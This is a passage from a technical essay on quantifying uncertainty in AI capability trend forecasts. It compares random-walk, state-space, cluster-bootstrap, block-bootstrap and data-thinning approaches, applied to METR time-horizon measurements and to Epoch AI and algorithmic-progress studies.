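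A K of 1.62 is in line with other fast-moving technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, and fitted two curves to this relation. At the AI drift, one curve gives a K of about 1.1 doublings and the other about 1.9. Both values are extrapolations, because the fastest-improving technology they studied, DNA sequencing, improved only half as fast as AI.

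From Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon must double another 4.97 times to reach 167 hours, which at the central drift takes until mid-December 2027. The 95% band first includes 167 hours in July 2026 and includes it at every later date, so the milestone date has no upper bound at that level. The 80% band gives a range from November 2026 to September 2032.

The random walk's central date is also less stable than the fixed line's. Adding Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of just under 12 hours, makes the random walk's date five months earlier, in July 2027. The fixed line's date moves only two months, from October to August. Starting the series with GPT-4 1106 instead of the original GPT-4 would also change the doubling time, to 116 days.

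### Measurement noise mistaken for shocks

One objection to the random walk is how it treats models released close together. Claude Opus 4 came out 36 days after o3, and its horizon was 0.26 doublings shorter. The random walk treats this drop as a permanent loss of AI capability, though o3 still existed and a different company had built Claude Opus 4. Much of the difference could be error in measuring two models of similar ability.

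METR's own figures show that measured time horizons can shift even when the models do not change. When METR (2026) ran o3 on the same older tasks with two different sets of test software, it got horizons of 94 and 78 minutes, a difference of 0.27 doublings. On METR's previous task suite, the second GPT-4 was 0.65 doublings ahead of the first, but on the current suite it is 0.04 ahead.

Noise of this kind inflates K most when models are close together in time, because a small error then looks like fast movement. The three shortest gaps cover 17% of the period but contribute 47% of the estimated K². If much of that is noise, the true shocks are smaller and the standard error of 0.99 overstates the uncertainty in the drift.

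A state-space model separates the two by distinguishing the true level of the frontier from what an evaluator measures. For release i, with level ℓ and a gap of Δ years before the next release:

yᵢ = ℓᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ has variance R

ℓᵢ₊₁ = ℓᵢ + μΔ + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ has variance K²Δ

The measurement error ε affects only one AI model, while the shock η carries over to all later ones. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026), which applies this kind of statistical model to language processing, calls them observation noise and process noise, and notes that they represent everything the statistical model leaves out, not true randomness. The statistical model reduces to the random walk when R is zero and to the fixed line with independent errors when K is zero.

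The standard way to estimate the level is the Kalman filter, which predicts each new horizon and then moves the estimate part of the way from the prediction to the measurement. Suppose the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.40 doublings and K is 1.26. The estimate moves 90% of the way for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which followed a gap of 287 days, because the frontier had plenty of time to change. It moves only 63% of the way for Claude Opus 4, which came 36 days after o3.

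R and K can both be estimated because they affect the data differently. Shocks make the changes larger over longer gaps, whereas noise adds 2R to the variance of every change, regardless of the gap. Noise also makes successive changes alternate, because when a model's horizon is measured too high, the rise to that model looks too big and the rise to the next one too small. The shocks around o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 alternate in this way, but the four before them are two negatives followed by two positives.

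Seven changes are far too few to determine the ratio of R to K². Each row of the next table shows a fit with that ratio fixed and everything else estimated from the eight horizons. The last column gives each fit's likelihood (how probable it makes the data) relative to that of the best row.

| Measurement noise (doublings) | K (doublings) | Drift (doublings a year) | Standard error of drift | Relative likelihood |
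|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random walk) | 1.62 | 2.41 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 1.43 | 2.44 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 1.26 | 2.49 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.62 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.88 (fixed line) | 0 | 2.79 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The models in the first three rows fit about equally well. The fixed line fits worst, but a factor of three in likelihood is weak evidence against it. Its figure falls to 0.14 when the likelihood allows for uncertainty in the slope, which is stronger evidence against the fixed line but doesn't rule it out.

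METR's intervals for the eight horizons provide an outside estimate of the noise, corresponding to a standard deviation of about half a doubling on average. Part of that error is common to all models tested on the same tasks, so the independent part is smaller, and the row with 0.40 is a reasonable guess. In that row, the 95% range for the milestone runs from August 2026 to 2039, so it now has an end, though a very late one. Testing more models from the same period would average out the noise, but even an unlimited number would lower the standard error only from 0.79 to 0.76. The remaining error comes from the shocks themselves, and only a longer record can reduce it.

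Some errors fit neither category. The largest shock in the series, the 1.69 doublings between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may come partly from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in task difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. That part of the jump is never reversed, so a state-space model would count the error as a permanent gain in capability.

A fuller approach would fit the random walk to the underlying passes and fails. Political scientists do something similar when they track legislators' views through changing sets of votes. *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (2025) describes models in which a hidden trait follows a random walk and is observed only through answers to questions. It also warns that the variance grows over time, which can make later values look more extreme than they are. For AI, that risk would be greatest for the newest models,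 for which there are few long tasks.

### The two intervals together

The fixed line and the random walk give similar central dates for the 167-hour horizon, October and December 2027 respectively. The range around the date runs from January 2027 to January 2029 if errors are temporary and independent, but has no upper limit if shocks are permanent. Both models use the same eight horizons, so the width of the range comes mostly from an assumption about whether shocks last, and the eight horizons provide little evidence about that.

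The two ranges differ mostly at the late end. The random walk's range starts only six months earlier than the fixed line's, and those months have already passed. In November 2026 the frontier was reportedly at about a working week, well short of 167 hours. A forecaster who gives January 2029 as the latest plausible date relies heavily on the errors being temporary, and the experience of 53 other technologies is a reason to doubt that they are.

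The year since Claude Opus 4.5 gives a little support to the narrower view. For 20 November 2026, the random walk predicts a horizon of 28 hours, with a 95% range of about 1 to 680 hours. If the working week counts as a 40-hour horizon, the forecast was off by only half a doubling. An error that small would happen about one time in five if K were 1.62. The shocks may therefore be smaller than estimated, but one year of data is too little to establish that.

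## Resampling whole clusters and blocks

The intervals so far depend on an assumed formula for the errors, such as a constant correlation within clusters, a gradual decay or a random walk. The bootstrap needs no such formula. An analyst draws many artificial datasets from the real one, refits the line to each, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. The analyst still has to choose what to draw, and that choice determines which kinds of dependence the interval accounts for.

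### Drawing models one at a time

The ordinary bootstrap draws single models. For the eight models from METR's suite, it works like this:

1. Draw eight models at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Fit a line to the drawn models and record its slope.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the slopes as the interval.

Eight models can form 6,435 different resamples, and any given model is missing from about a third of the draws.

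The ordinary bootstrap draws each model independently, which removes the dependence between models. An artificial dataset may contain only one of o3 and GPT-5, so an error that the two share rarely has its full effect on the slope. The bootstrap reproduces the eight terms for single models in the slope's true variance but sets the 28 terms for pairs to zero.

In large samples, its standard error therefore approaches the one that the Newey–West formula gives when it ignores all correlation between releases. For the eight models that formula gives 0.36 doublings a year, almost the same as the 0.35 from the usual formula. Like the usual formula, the ordinary bootstrap also treats near-duplicates as new evidence, so adding a nearly identical copy of every model shrinks its standard error by a factor of about 1.4. (METR's own bootstrap draws tasks and runs, not models.)

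### Drawing whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap changes only the first step. The analyst groups the models into clusters, draws with replacement as many clusters as the data contain, and includes every model in each drawn cluster. If the clusters are developers, o3 and GPT-5 now appear together or not at all, so any error they share moves the slope in every resample that includes them.

Resampling whole clusters doesn't require a value for the correlation within a cluster, which can vary across clusters and pairs of models. The clusters must be independent of each other, and there must be many of them, because the method estimates uncertainty only from the spread between clusters.

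The eight models come from two developers, so resampling by developer allows only three distinct resamples: OpenAI twice, Anthropic twice, or one of each. The table shows the doubling time in days for each resample, with models clustered by developer and by release period.

| Clusters | First drawn twice (25% chance) | One of each (50%) | Second drawn twice (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | 132 | 131 | 113 |
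| Before 2025, during 2025 | 859 | 131 | 118 |

Resampling developers as clusters gives a 95% interval of 113 to 132 days, compared with 100 to 190 days when assuming eight independent models. Cluster resampling is meant to allow for dependence, but here it produces a much narrower interval, with the estimate of 131 days almost at its upper end.

The interval is narrow because the two developers happen to have similar growth rates. Anthropic's rate is very uncertain because it comes from three models released within nine months, but the cluster bootstrap never varies the models within a cluster, so the interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

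With periods as clusters, the interval runs from 118 to 859 days. The three early models improved very little between March 2023 and May 2024, and a line fitted to them alone would not reach a 167-hour horizon until 2050. Neither interval is a usable measure of uncertainty, because each comes from only three possible fits.

Clustered standard errors, which use a formula instead of resampling, fail in the same way. The formula multiplies each model's residual by its release date minus the average release date, sums these products within each cluster, and squares the totals. Because the products add up to zero over all eight models, the totals for two clusters are always equal and opposite. Here they are −0.12 for OpenAI and +0.12 for Anthropic, and the standard error is 0.03 doublings a year, less than a tenth of the usual 0.35.

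The standard small-sample correction raises this to 0.04. Two clusters leave one degree of freedom, so the 95% multiplier is 12.7 instead of 2.45. The resulting interval of 2.2 to 3.3 doublings a year is still narrower than the 1.9 to 3.7 obtained by assuming independence.

Resampling only five clusters can also give a misleading interval. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) used five datasets to compare methods of predicting how well a rule for allocating treatments would work. Two of the methods differed in error by 0.015 on average, and resampling the datasets gave a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.027. Li warns that this interval is narrow because the differences within the datasets were similar, and that five clusters don't carry much information.

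### Flipping signs instead of redrawing

The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed in 2008, keeps every model in every artificial dataset and changes the signs of the residuals. It tests one hypothetical growth rate at a time:

1. Choose a growth rate to test, such as 1.8 doublings a year, and fit the best line with exactly that slope.
2. Calculate each model's residual from this line.
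3. Toss a coin for each cluster. On heads, leave its residuals as they are; on tails, reverse the signs of all of them.
4. Add the residuals back to the line to create new horizons at the original release dates.
5. Fit an ordinary line to the new horizons. Subtract the tested growth rate from its slope and divide by the clustered standard error, which gives a t-statistic.
6. Repeat this for many sets of coin tosses. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics at least as large in magnitude as the real one.

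The 95% interval contains every growth rate that the test doesn't reject at the 5% level. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps or reverses the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together, so the artificial data retain the correlation within the cluster. The ordinary wild bootstrap loses this correlation because it chooses the sign independently for each model.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, explains why this version usually performs better than redrawing clusters. It keeps the release dates and cluster sizes the same in every artificial dataset, whereas redrawing clusters of five and three models can produce a dataset of six, eight or ten models with a different range of release dates. The guide also finds that taking residuals from the line with the tested slope generally works better in small samples than taking them from the ordinary fitted line.

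Cameron, Gelbach and Miller tested the method in simulations, some based on the wage data of Bertrand and colleagues. They focused on samples of about five to thirty clusters, in which standard clustered tests reject too many true hypotheses. Where the standard methods rejected a true hypothesis 10% of the time, the bootstrap rejected it 5% of the time, as intended.

The wild cluster bootstrap can't give a useful interval for a trend with only two or three clusters, though. With three clusters, the coin tosses have eight possible outcomes. Three heads reproduce the real data, and three tails give a t-statistic of the same magnitude with the opposite sign. At least two of the eight outcomes are therefore as extreme as the real result, so the p-value is at least 2/8, or 0.25. The test can't reject any growth rate at the 5% level, so the 95% interval contains every growth rate.

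With G clusters, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2^G:

| Clusters | Distinct resamples of clusters | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 35 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 126 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 462 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 6,435 | 256 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 1,352,078 | 4,096 | 0.0005 |

A two-sided test therefore needs at least six clusters to reach 5% significance. With six, it rejects a growth rate only if the real t-statistic is larger in magnitude than that of every other sign pattern, except the one with every sign reversed.

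*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) defines the p-value as the share of artificial t-statistics that are more extreme than the real one, which excludes the two that tie with it. The p-value can therefore be zero even with three clusters, but that result is not trustworthy. Three clusters produce only four different magnitudes of the t-statistic, so the real one will be the largest by chance about 25% of the time, and each time the test would reject a true growth rate.

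For fewer than about twelve clusters, the same paper recommends replacing the coin with a distribution that has more possible values. It suggests Webb's six-value distribution, which gives three clusters 216 possible patterns instead of eight. The p-value can then take many more values, but it still depends on how three clusters happened to turn out.

### Base model, developer or period

Frontier models can be grouped in several ways, and larger groups allow for more dependence but leave fewer clusters. Grouping by base model would leave the most clusters, but it is the riskiest choice because outsiders often have to guess which releases share a base, and some errors persist across several base models at one company.

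Developers are easy to identify, and each developer's cluster includes all of its base models. But few companies build frontier models, so a record of the frontier is unlikely to contain many more than six developer clusters. Clustering by developer also misses the dependence that matters most for a growth rate, which comes from methods that several companies adopt at once.

Grouping by release period deals with this, but the boundaries are arbitrary. If one period ends on 30 April 2025, o3 and Claude Opus 4 are in different clusters, and the bootstrap treats their errors as independent although the models came out 36 days apart. Longer periods have fewer such boundaries but also give fewer clusters. Even with half-year periods, three years of data give only six.

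*Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) proposes a formal test of whether a finer grouping is sufficient. The test compares the estimated uncertainty under the finer grouping with that under a coarser one, and uses the wild bootstrap to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. An analyst with a long record could use it to compare clustering by base model with clustering by developer. With only two developers, though, the test would have almost no power, so a failure to reject the finer grouping would be little evidence that it was adequate.

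### Clusters that overlap

A model belongs to a developer and a period at the same time, and neither grouping contains the other. Economists often handle such overlaps by calculating the variance three times:

V = V_developer + V_period − V_both

V_both clusters models only if they share both a developer and a period. Subtracting it avoids counting pairs of such models twice.

Clustering the eight models by developer gives a standard error of 0.03 doublings a year, clustering by period gives 0.15, and the combined formula gives 0.07. All three are far below the usual standard error of 0.35 because there are only two developer clusters and two period clusters. In other datasets, the combined formula can give a negative variance.

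A more cautious approach merges all clusters that have a model in common. The early OpenAI models share a developer with GPT-5, which shares a period with the three Anthropic models, so all eight end up in one cluster, leaving nothing to resample. Distillation between companies would merge clusters in the same way. Larger datasets don't avoid this problem if most companies release models in most periods.

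### Blocks of consecutive releases

If correlation fades with time, sharp boundaries between clusters are unnecessary. Kunsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, extended the bootstrap to time series by drawing runs of consecutive observations. The moving-block bootstrap applies to a capability trend as follows:

1. Fit the line and list the residuals in order of release.
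2. Choose a block length ℓ and list every run of ℓ consecutive residuals. A series of n residuals contains n − ℓ + 1 such runs, which overlap.
3. Draw runs at random with replacement and join them end to end until there are n residuals, cutting the last run short if necessary.
4. Add these residuals to the fitted line at the original release dates.
5. Refit the line, record the slope, and repeat.

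The method assumes the series is stationary, meaning that its average and pattern of correlations don't change over time. Horizons that grow exponentially are not stationary, so the analyst resamples the residuals instead. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, the residuals are not stationary either, and it makes more sense to resample the changes between releases, adjusted for the length of each gap.

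The first and last residuals appear in fewer runs than the others. With ℓ = 2, the original GPT-4's large residual of +1.20 is in only one of the seven runs, while most other residuals are in two. The stationary bootstrap, which Politis and Romano introduced in 1994, avoids this imbalance by joining the end of the series to its beginning. It also makes the block lengths random. After each residual, it jumps to a random place in the series with probability q and otherwise takes the next residual, so the average block length is 1/q. However, joining the ends creates an artificial link from Claude Opus 4.5 back to GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier.

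### How long a block should be

Short blocks break up the dependence, because each block is drawn independently of the others. Longer blocks preserve more of it but leave fewer blocks to draw from. Kunsch's theory requires the block length to grow with the dataset while becoming an ever smaller fraction of it.

Bühlmann's (2002) review, *Bootstraps for Time Series*, describes a close link between the block bootstrap and formulas such as Newey–West. In large samples, a bootstrap with blocks of length ℓ gives correlations between observations k apart a weight of 1 − k/ℓ, and ignores those ℓ or more apart. Newey–West standard errors use the same weights, with K + 1 in place of ℓ.

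These weights show how much dependence a block length misses. If successive residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of an average over a long series is 3 times as large as independence implies. Blocks of two would give a factor of only 1.5, blocks of four 2.1, blocks of ten 2.6 and blocks of twenty 2.8. But a trend fitted to twenty models contains only two non-overlapping blocks of ten.

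The best block length for estimating a variance is proportional to the cube root of the number of observations. If the constant were 1, the best length would be 2 for eight models, about 3 for twenty and about 5 for a hundred. But the constant depends on the unknown correlations and on the quantity of interest. Bühlmann describes two procedures for estimating the best length from the data, but warns that automatic selection is difficult and that analysts have no good diagnostic tools for it. Even with the best length, the typical error in the estimated variance shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many models.

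The eight models are too few for any block length to work:

| Block length | Possible sequences of blocks | Standard error of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 million | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2,401 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 216 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

A block length of 1 is the ordinary bootstrap applied to residuals. Its standard error is below the usual 0.35 because residuals are on average smaller than the true errors, and multiplying by √(8/6) removes the difference. Longer blocks should increase the standard error if errors persist, but here it falls after ℓ = 2. With ℓ = 8 there is only one block, which reproduces the original data every time, so the uncertainty appears to be zero. For comparison, fitting the line by generalised least squares with an assumed correlation time of six months gave a standard error of 0.50.

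Release dates are also irregular, so a block of three releases covers 87 days if it starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 476 days if it starts with GPT-4 1106. Errors that persist for a few months would link all the models in the first block but hardly any in the second. An analyst with enough data could define blocks by calendar time instead.

A block bootstrap moves residuals to new dates, so it also assumes that their size doesn't depend on the date. Most of the scatter comes from the three oldest models, and the block bootstrap spreads it over the whole period. The wild bootstrap avoids this problem by leaving each residual with its own model.

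Bühlmann finds that another method, the autoregressive sieve, often outperforms block resampling for series in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a shock. The sieve estimates the weights, redraws the shocks and builds new series from both, so it can reproduce persistence without long blocks. However, it relies on the estimated autocorrelation, which is biased downwards in short series, so it would probably also give intervals that are too narrow for a trend with ten or twenty AI models.

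### Leaving out a developer or a period

Even with so few clusters, an analyst can refit the line leaving out one cluster at a time. The table divides the releases into three periods for this check.

| Models left out | Models remaining | Doubling time (days) | Line reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 131 | October 2027 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 132 | October 2027 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 113 | June 2027 |
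| March 2023 to May 2024 | 5 | 118 | June 2027 |
| February to May 2025 | 5 | 133 | October 2027 |
| August to November 2025 | 6 | 140 | January 2028 |

The central estimate does not depend heavily on any one group. Removing any single group changes the doubling time by at most 18 days, and the date the line reaches 167 hours stays within a seven-month range. This matters because a trend that disappeared without one company's models would be a poor basis for forecasting the industry.

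The range from 113 to 140 days is not a confidence interval, because nothing ensures that such a range would contain the true doubling time in 95% of cases. Most of the refits share many models, so their results are bound to be similar, and an error common to all the models would remain in every refit.

The jackknife, a standard formula, converts the spread of such refits into a standard error. It gives 0.24 doublings a year when the groups are developers and 0.29 when they are the three periods. Both are below 0.35, which shows again how unreliable estimates from two or three clusters are. Kunsch's paper adapts the jackknife to time series by leaving out each block of consecutive observations in turn. Epoch AI has removed contiguous blocks from its data as a check.

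### Interval widths in AI evaluations

Some recent evaluations of language models report how much resampling clusters changed their intervals. In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how language models reply to one another in forum discussions. Each conversation has an opening post, a reply from one model and a second reply from another. They measured, for example, how often replies contained hedged claims.

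Conversations between the same two models are not independent evidence about how models in general behave. For a comparison of four models from different families, Zhang and colleagues first resampled the pairings of models and then the conversations within each chosen pairing. The 95% intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as when they resampled all conversations independently, so the variance was about 2.25 times as large. Both ratios are rough estimates because there were only five pairings.

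Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had far more clusters in *What Proves You Wrong*. Four models each proposed an experiment based on each of 200 sets of research papers. Another model then judged the proposals in pairs, making six comparisons per set and 1,200 in all. The six comparisons for each set share the same papers and the same four proposals.

Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals for the models' scores by 11% to 27%, which corresponds to multiplying the variance by 1.2 to 1.6. The four models still ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples under both methods, because the gaps between most of them were large.

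These two comparisons concern conversations and pairs of proposals, not trends over time. Forecasters can't use them to work out how much to widen the interval for a growth rate, because the effect of a shared error on that rate also depends on the models' release dates. Wang and colleagues had 200 sets of papers to resample, but forecasters would have to resample clusters of models, and far fewer of those exist.

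Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, come closer, because each observation in their main analysis is a model. They asked language models to forecast quantities that grow rapidly and may then collapse, such as cases in an epidemic or a country's wealth in a strategy game. They compared each model's accuracy with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the longest forecasts in the game, more capable models were less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.42 across 28 models.

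The researchers calculated intervals by resampling individual models 10,000 times, using 26 to 29 models depending on the task. The interval for the game was −0.72 to −0.02, and would have included zero if it were only about 5% wider at the upper end. The researchers acknowledge that their models are heavily clustered. The 28 models include two names for the same Mistral model, two versions of a Grok model that differ only in a setting, and three sizes of GPT-5.

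They therefore repeated the analysis without each of the seven developers in turn. The correlation stayed negative every time, ranging from −0.35 to −0.53, and was statistically significant in five of the seven cases. Without OpenAI's ten models it was −0.37 and no longer significant. These significance tests still treat the remaining models as independent, so they check each company's influence but don't correct for the clustering.

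Merrill and colleagues also tested the relationship within single developers, which removes any constant difference between companies. They used permutation tests, which don't require a large sample. An exact test reassigns the accuracy scores among a developer's models in every possible order and counts how often the correlation is at least as strong as the observed one. For OpenAI's ten models, the correlation was −0.80 (p = 0.008, estimated from 200,000 random orders because ten models can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways). For Anthropic's five models, it was −0.82 (p = 0.13). They describe 0.13 as the lowest possible p-value with five models, but their own formula, 2/N!, gives 0.017.

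The test calculates p-values exactly, but it assumes that the models within a company are interchangeable if capability has no effect on accuracy. Three sizes of GPT-5 are likely to have similar errors, so the p-value for OpenAI may be too low. Persistent errors in a capability trend would also violate this assumption.

The permutation test could be used to check whether a company's models have improved at all on METR's horizons. OpenAI's five horizons rise with every release, which gives the lowest p-value possible with five models, 2/120, or 0.017. Anthropic's three also rise every time, but the lowest p-value possible with three models is 2/6, or 0.33. To test a particular growth rate, one would permute the deviations from a line with that slope. With three models, the test could not reject any rate at the 5% level.

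## Thinning the data and modelling lineage

Resampling needs many clusters, but frontier models come from only a few developers. An analyst can instead thin the data to a smaller set of less closely related models, or keep every model and include the dependence in the equation for the trend.

### Which models to keep

The most common thinning rule keeps only record-setters, the models that scored higher than every earlier one. It removes near-duplicates released after a better model, and it suits forecasters who want to predict the best available capability. Among the eight models from METR's suite, it removes only Claude Opus 4, whose time horizon was shorter than o3's. But models that fall just short of a record are also informative. Claude Opus 4 was released a month after o3 and came within 0.26 doublings of o3's horizon, which is some evidence that o3's score was not a fluke.

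Another rule keeps one release per generation. Grouped by name, the eight models form five generations: GPT-4 (three models), Claude 3.7, o3, Claude 4 (two models) and GPT-5. The rule discards all data on progress within a generation, and the analyst still has to choose which release to keep.

| Models kept | Number | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 131 | 100–190 |
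| Record-setters | 7 | 131 | 96–206 |
| First of each generation | 5 | 155 | 123–210 |
| Last of each generation | 5 | 90 | 68–133 |

The line through the first releases reaches a 167-hour horizon in February 2028, and the line through the last releases reaches it in January 2027. Neither interval includes the uncertainty from choosing between first and last releases. Averaging the dates and log horizons within each generation avoids this choice and gives a doubling time of 117 days.

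Thinning can also make an interval too narrow. Fitting only the first releases gives an interval for the slope of 1.7 to 3.0 doublings a year, compared with 1.9 to 3.7 for all eight models. The interval narrows because the rule drops GPT-4 1106 and GPT-4o, which account for much of the scatter around the line.

A third option is to cap the number of models kept from each paper, developer or base model. Suppose a paper reports 14 models whose errors have a correlation of 0.45. For estimating an average, the 14 carry as much information as 2.0 independent models, and any three of them carry as much as 1.6. A cap of three therefore discards 11 models but only about a fifth of the information. The remaining three are still correlated, though, and the analysis still counts them as three independent models.

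### How selecting records links the errors

Keeping only record-setters creates a dependence of its own, because each point has to exceed the last. If model i holds the record, a later model j enters the data only if

e_j > e_i − b(x_j − x_i)

where e is a model's error, x its release date and b the slope of the trend. The right-hand side is high if the previous record was far above the trend, so a high error tends to be followed by another high one. For example, o3 was 0.48 doublings above the line, and the line rose by 0.28 in the 36 days before Claude Opus 4 came out. Claude Opus 4 had to be at least 0.20 above the line to count, and it was 0.06 below.

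This effect shrinks as the gap between releases grows. If two models have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.88 doublings, keeping only the cases where the second beats the first gives their errors a correlation of 0.41 when the models are 36 days apart. The correlation falls to 0.20 at six months and 0.04 at a year. Thinning to record-setters therefore works worst when releases are frequent, which is also when near-duplicates are most common.

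Selecting records also favors lucky measurements. If three equally capable models come out together and each measurement has independent noise of 0.40 doublings, the highest score is on average 0.34 doublings too high, or about six weeks of progress. This bias grows as more companies compete for the record, making the trend look steeper than it is. If the aim is to forecast the best model, records set by models that really are better cause no such bias.

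### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration compared several ways of choosing the data. Its four measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, WeirdML and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. For each measure, it prepared the data in four ways:

- record-setters only
- the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
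- one row per day, carrying the best score so far forward
- one row per day, with values interpolated along a straight line between records

It then fitted eight curves to each dataset: a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that can accelerate. The smooth curves ranged from a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

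To compare the curves, the researchers used an expanding window. They fitted each curve to the earliest observations, at least four or five, and predicted all the later ones. Then they added the next observation and fitted and predicted again. They measured the errors at five distances, from the next observation alone to all observations within a year, and had decided beforehand to use six months as the main test. This method penalizes curves that follow noise in the early data. But successive windows share most of their data, so their prediction errors are not independent, and a few strong AI models can affect a curve's score in many windows.

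The stability check dropped one observation at a time or, for the daily data, a contiguous block of 10% of the rows. A curve joined the best-performing set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 or fewer releases, dropping one influential model is enough to add a curve to the set.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on every measure except WeirdML. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate. Epoch AI calls the stability check approximate and says it isn't meant to provide rigorous confidence intervals. Dropping one model changes a dataset much less than drawing a new set of models would, so the check understates the uncertainty.

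The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data. However, the four results are not independent, because three of the datasets come from the same list of record-setters and the fourth includes many of the same models.

Tests for acceleration can also find it where there is none. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on artificial data with steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real capability index, the same method put a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just below their threshold of 2. The 38% doesn't carry over to Epoch AI's test, which is different and penalizes overfitting.

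### Interpolated days are not observations

Daily interpolation gives every period equal weight, but it causes problems if an analyst treats the interpolated days as data. The eight models span 987 days, counting both ends. Interpolating between the seven record-setters gives a value for each day, and a line fitted to these values has a doubling time of 127 days.

The usual formula gives this slope a standard error of 0.03 doublings a year, compared with 0.40 for the seven models. The 95% interval is 125 to 130 days, too narrow to include the 131 days estimated from the actual models. Hourly interpolation would narrow the interval by another factor of almost five. But the measurements at two successive releases determine every row between them, so those rows add no information.

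Interpolation also weakens checks that drop blocks of rows. A block of 10% of the 987 days is 99 days long, so it can fall entirely within the 287-day gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and dropping it would then remove no measurements. Epoch AI used the daily data to compare curves and did not calculate standard errors from them.

### One correlation for each paper

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used both thinning and an explicit model of the dependence when estimating how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. The researchers collected results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and about 231 of the models had all the necessary information. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the study measured their performance by how well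 they predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

Their equation relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N, the size of its training data D, and its publication year Y:

L = (A/N^α) e^(−α′(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) e^(−β′(Y − Y₀))

Larger models and more data reduce the error, and the exponential terms reduce it further each year at a fixed size. The rates of improvement are therefore α′/α for parameters and β′/β for data, and adding them gives the rate for computing power.

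Several models often came from one paper, and 14 came from the paper on Meta's OPT models. To avoid overstating the precision of their estimates, the researchers kept at most three models per paper in the main analysis. This removed about 50 models according to the main text and about 35 according to the appendix. They found that the computing power needed had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

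The appendix models the dependence instead. It assumes that two models from the same paper have errors with correlation ρ, and that models from different papers are uncorrelated. If the models are listed paper by paper, the correlation matrix P is block-diagonal. Each paper has a square block with ones on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere, and every entry outside the blocks is zero. With n models, residuals ε and variance σ², the fit minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which apart from a constant is

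½ ln det P + (n/2) ln σ² + εᵀP⁻¹ε / (2σ²)

The last term replaces the usual sum of squares. Suppose a paper has two models and ρ is 0.45. If both residuals are +1, they contribute 1.38 to εᵀP⁻¹ε, compared with 2 if the errors were independent. If one is +1 and the other −1, they contribute 3.64. The fit therefore penalizes errors that a paper's models share less than a sum of squares would, and differences between their errors more.

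The first term stops the fit from choosing whatever ρ makes the last term smallest. For a paper with m models, the determinant is

(1 − ρ)^(m−1) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

so the fit can estimate ρ along with the rates of progress. Ho and colleagues resampled whole papers 100 times and typically found a ρ of about 0.45. The halving time was 8.1 months, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.8.

### Why the interval barely widened

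The second interval is 10.9 months wide, only 11% wider than the first, mainly because both analyses had already dealt with the dependence, one by capping and the other by modelling it. The natural baseline would be a fit that includes all the models and treats them as independent, but the paper doesn't report one.

Most clusters were also small. The full collection had about two models per paper, and two models with a correlation of 0.45 have a design effect of 1.45, which widens an interval by only 20%. Papers with many models have a larger effect, but there are few of them. Modelling the correlation also lets the researchers use the models that the cap removed, which recovers some of the lost precision.

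Models from one paper can make the estimated effect of size more precise. They often differ in size but share training methods, so comparing them shows how performance depends on size, without the error they have in common. The halving time depends on this effect and on the effect of time, which shared errors make less certain.

The change looks larger as a growth rate. The short ends of the two intervals, 4.5 and 2.9 months, correspond to efficiency gains of about 6-fold and 18-fold a year, while the long ends both correspond to about 1.8-fold. But with only 100 resamples, each end depends on the two or three most extreme fits, so some of this difference may be due to chance.

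The choice of equation mattered more than the correlation. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the equation, and pooling the ten that predicted best gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

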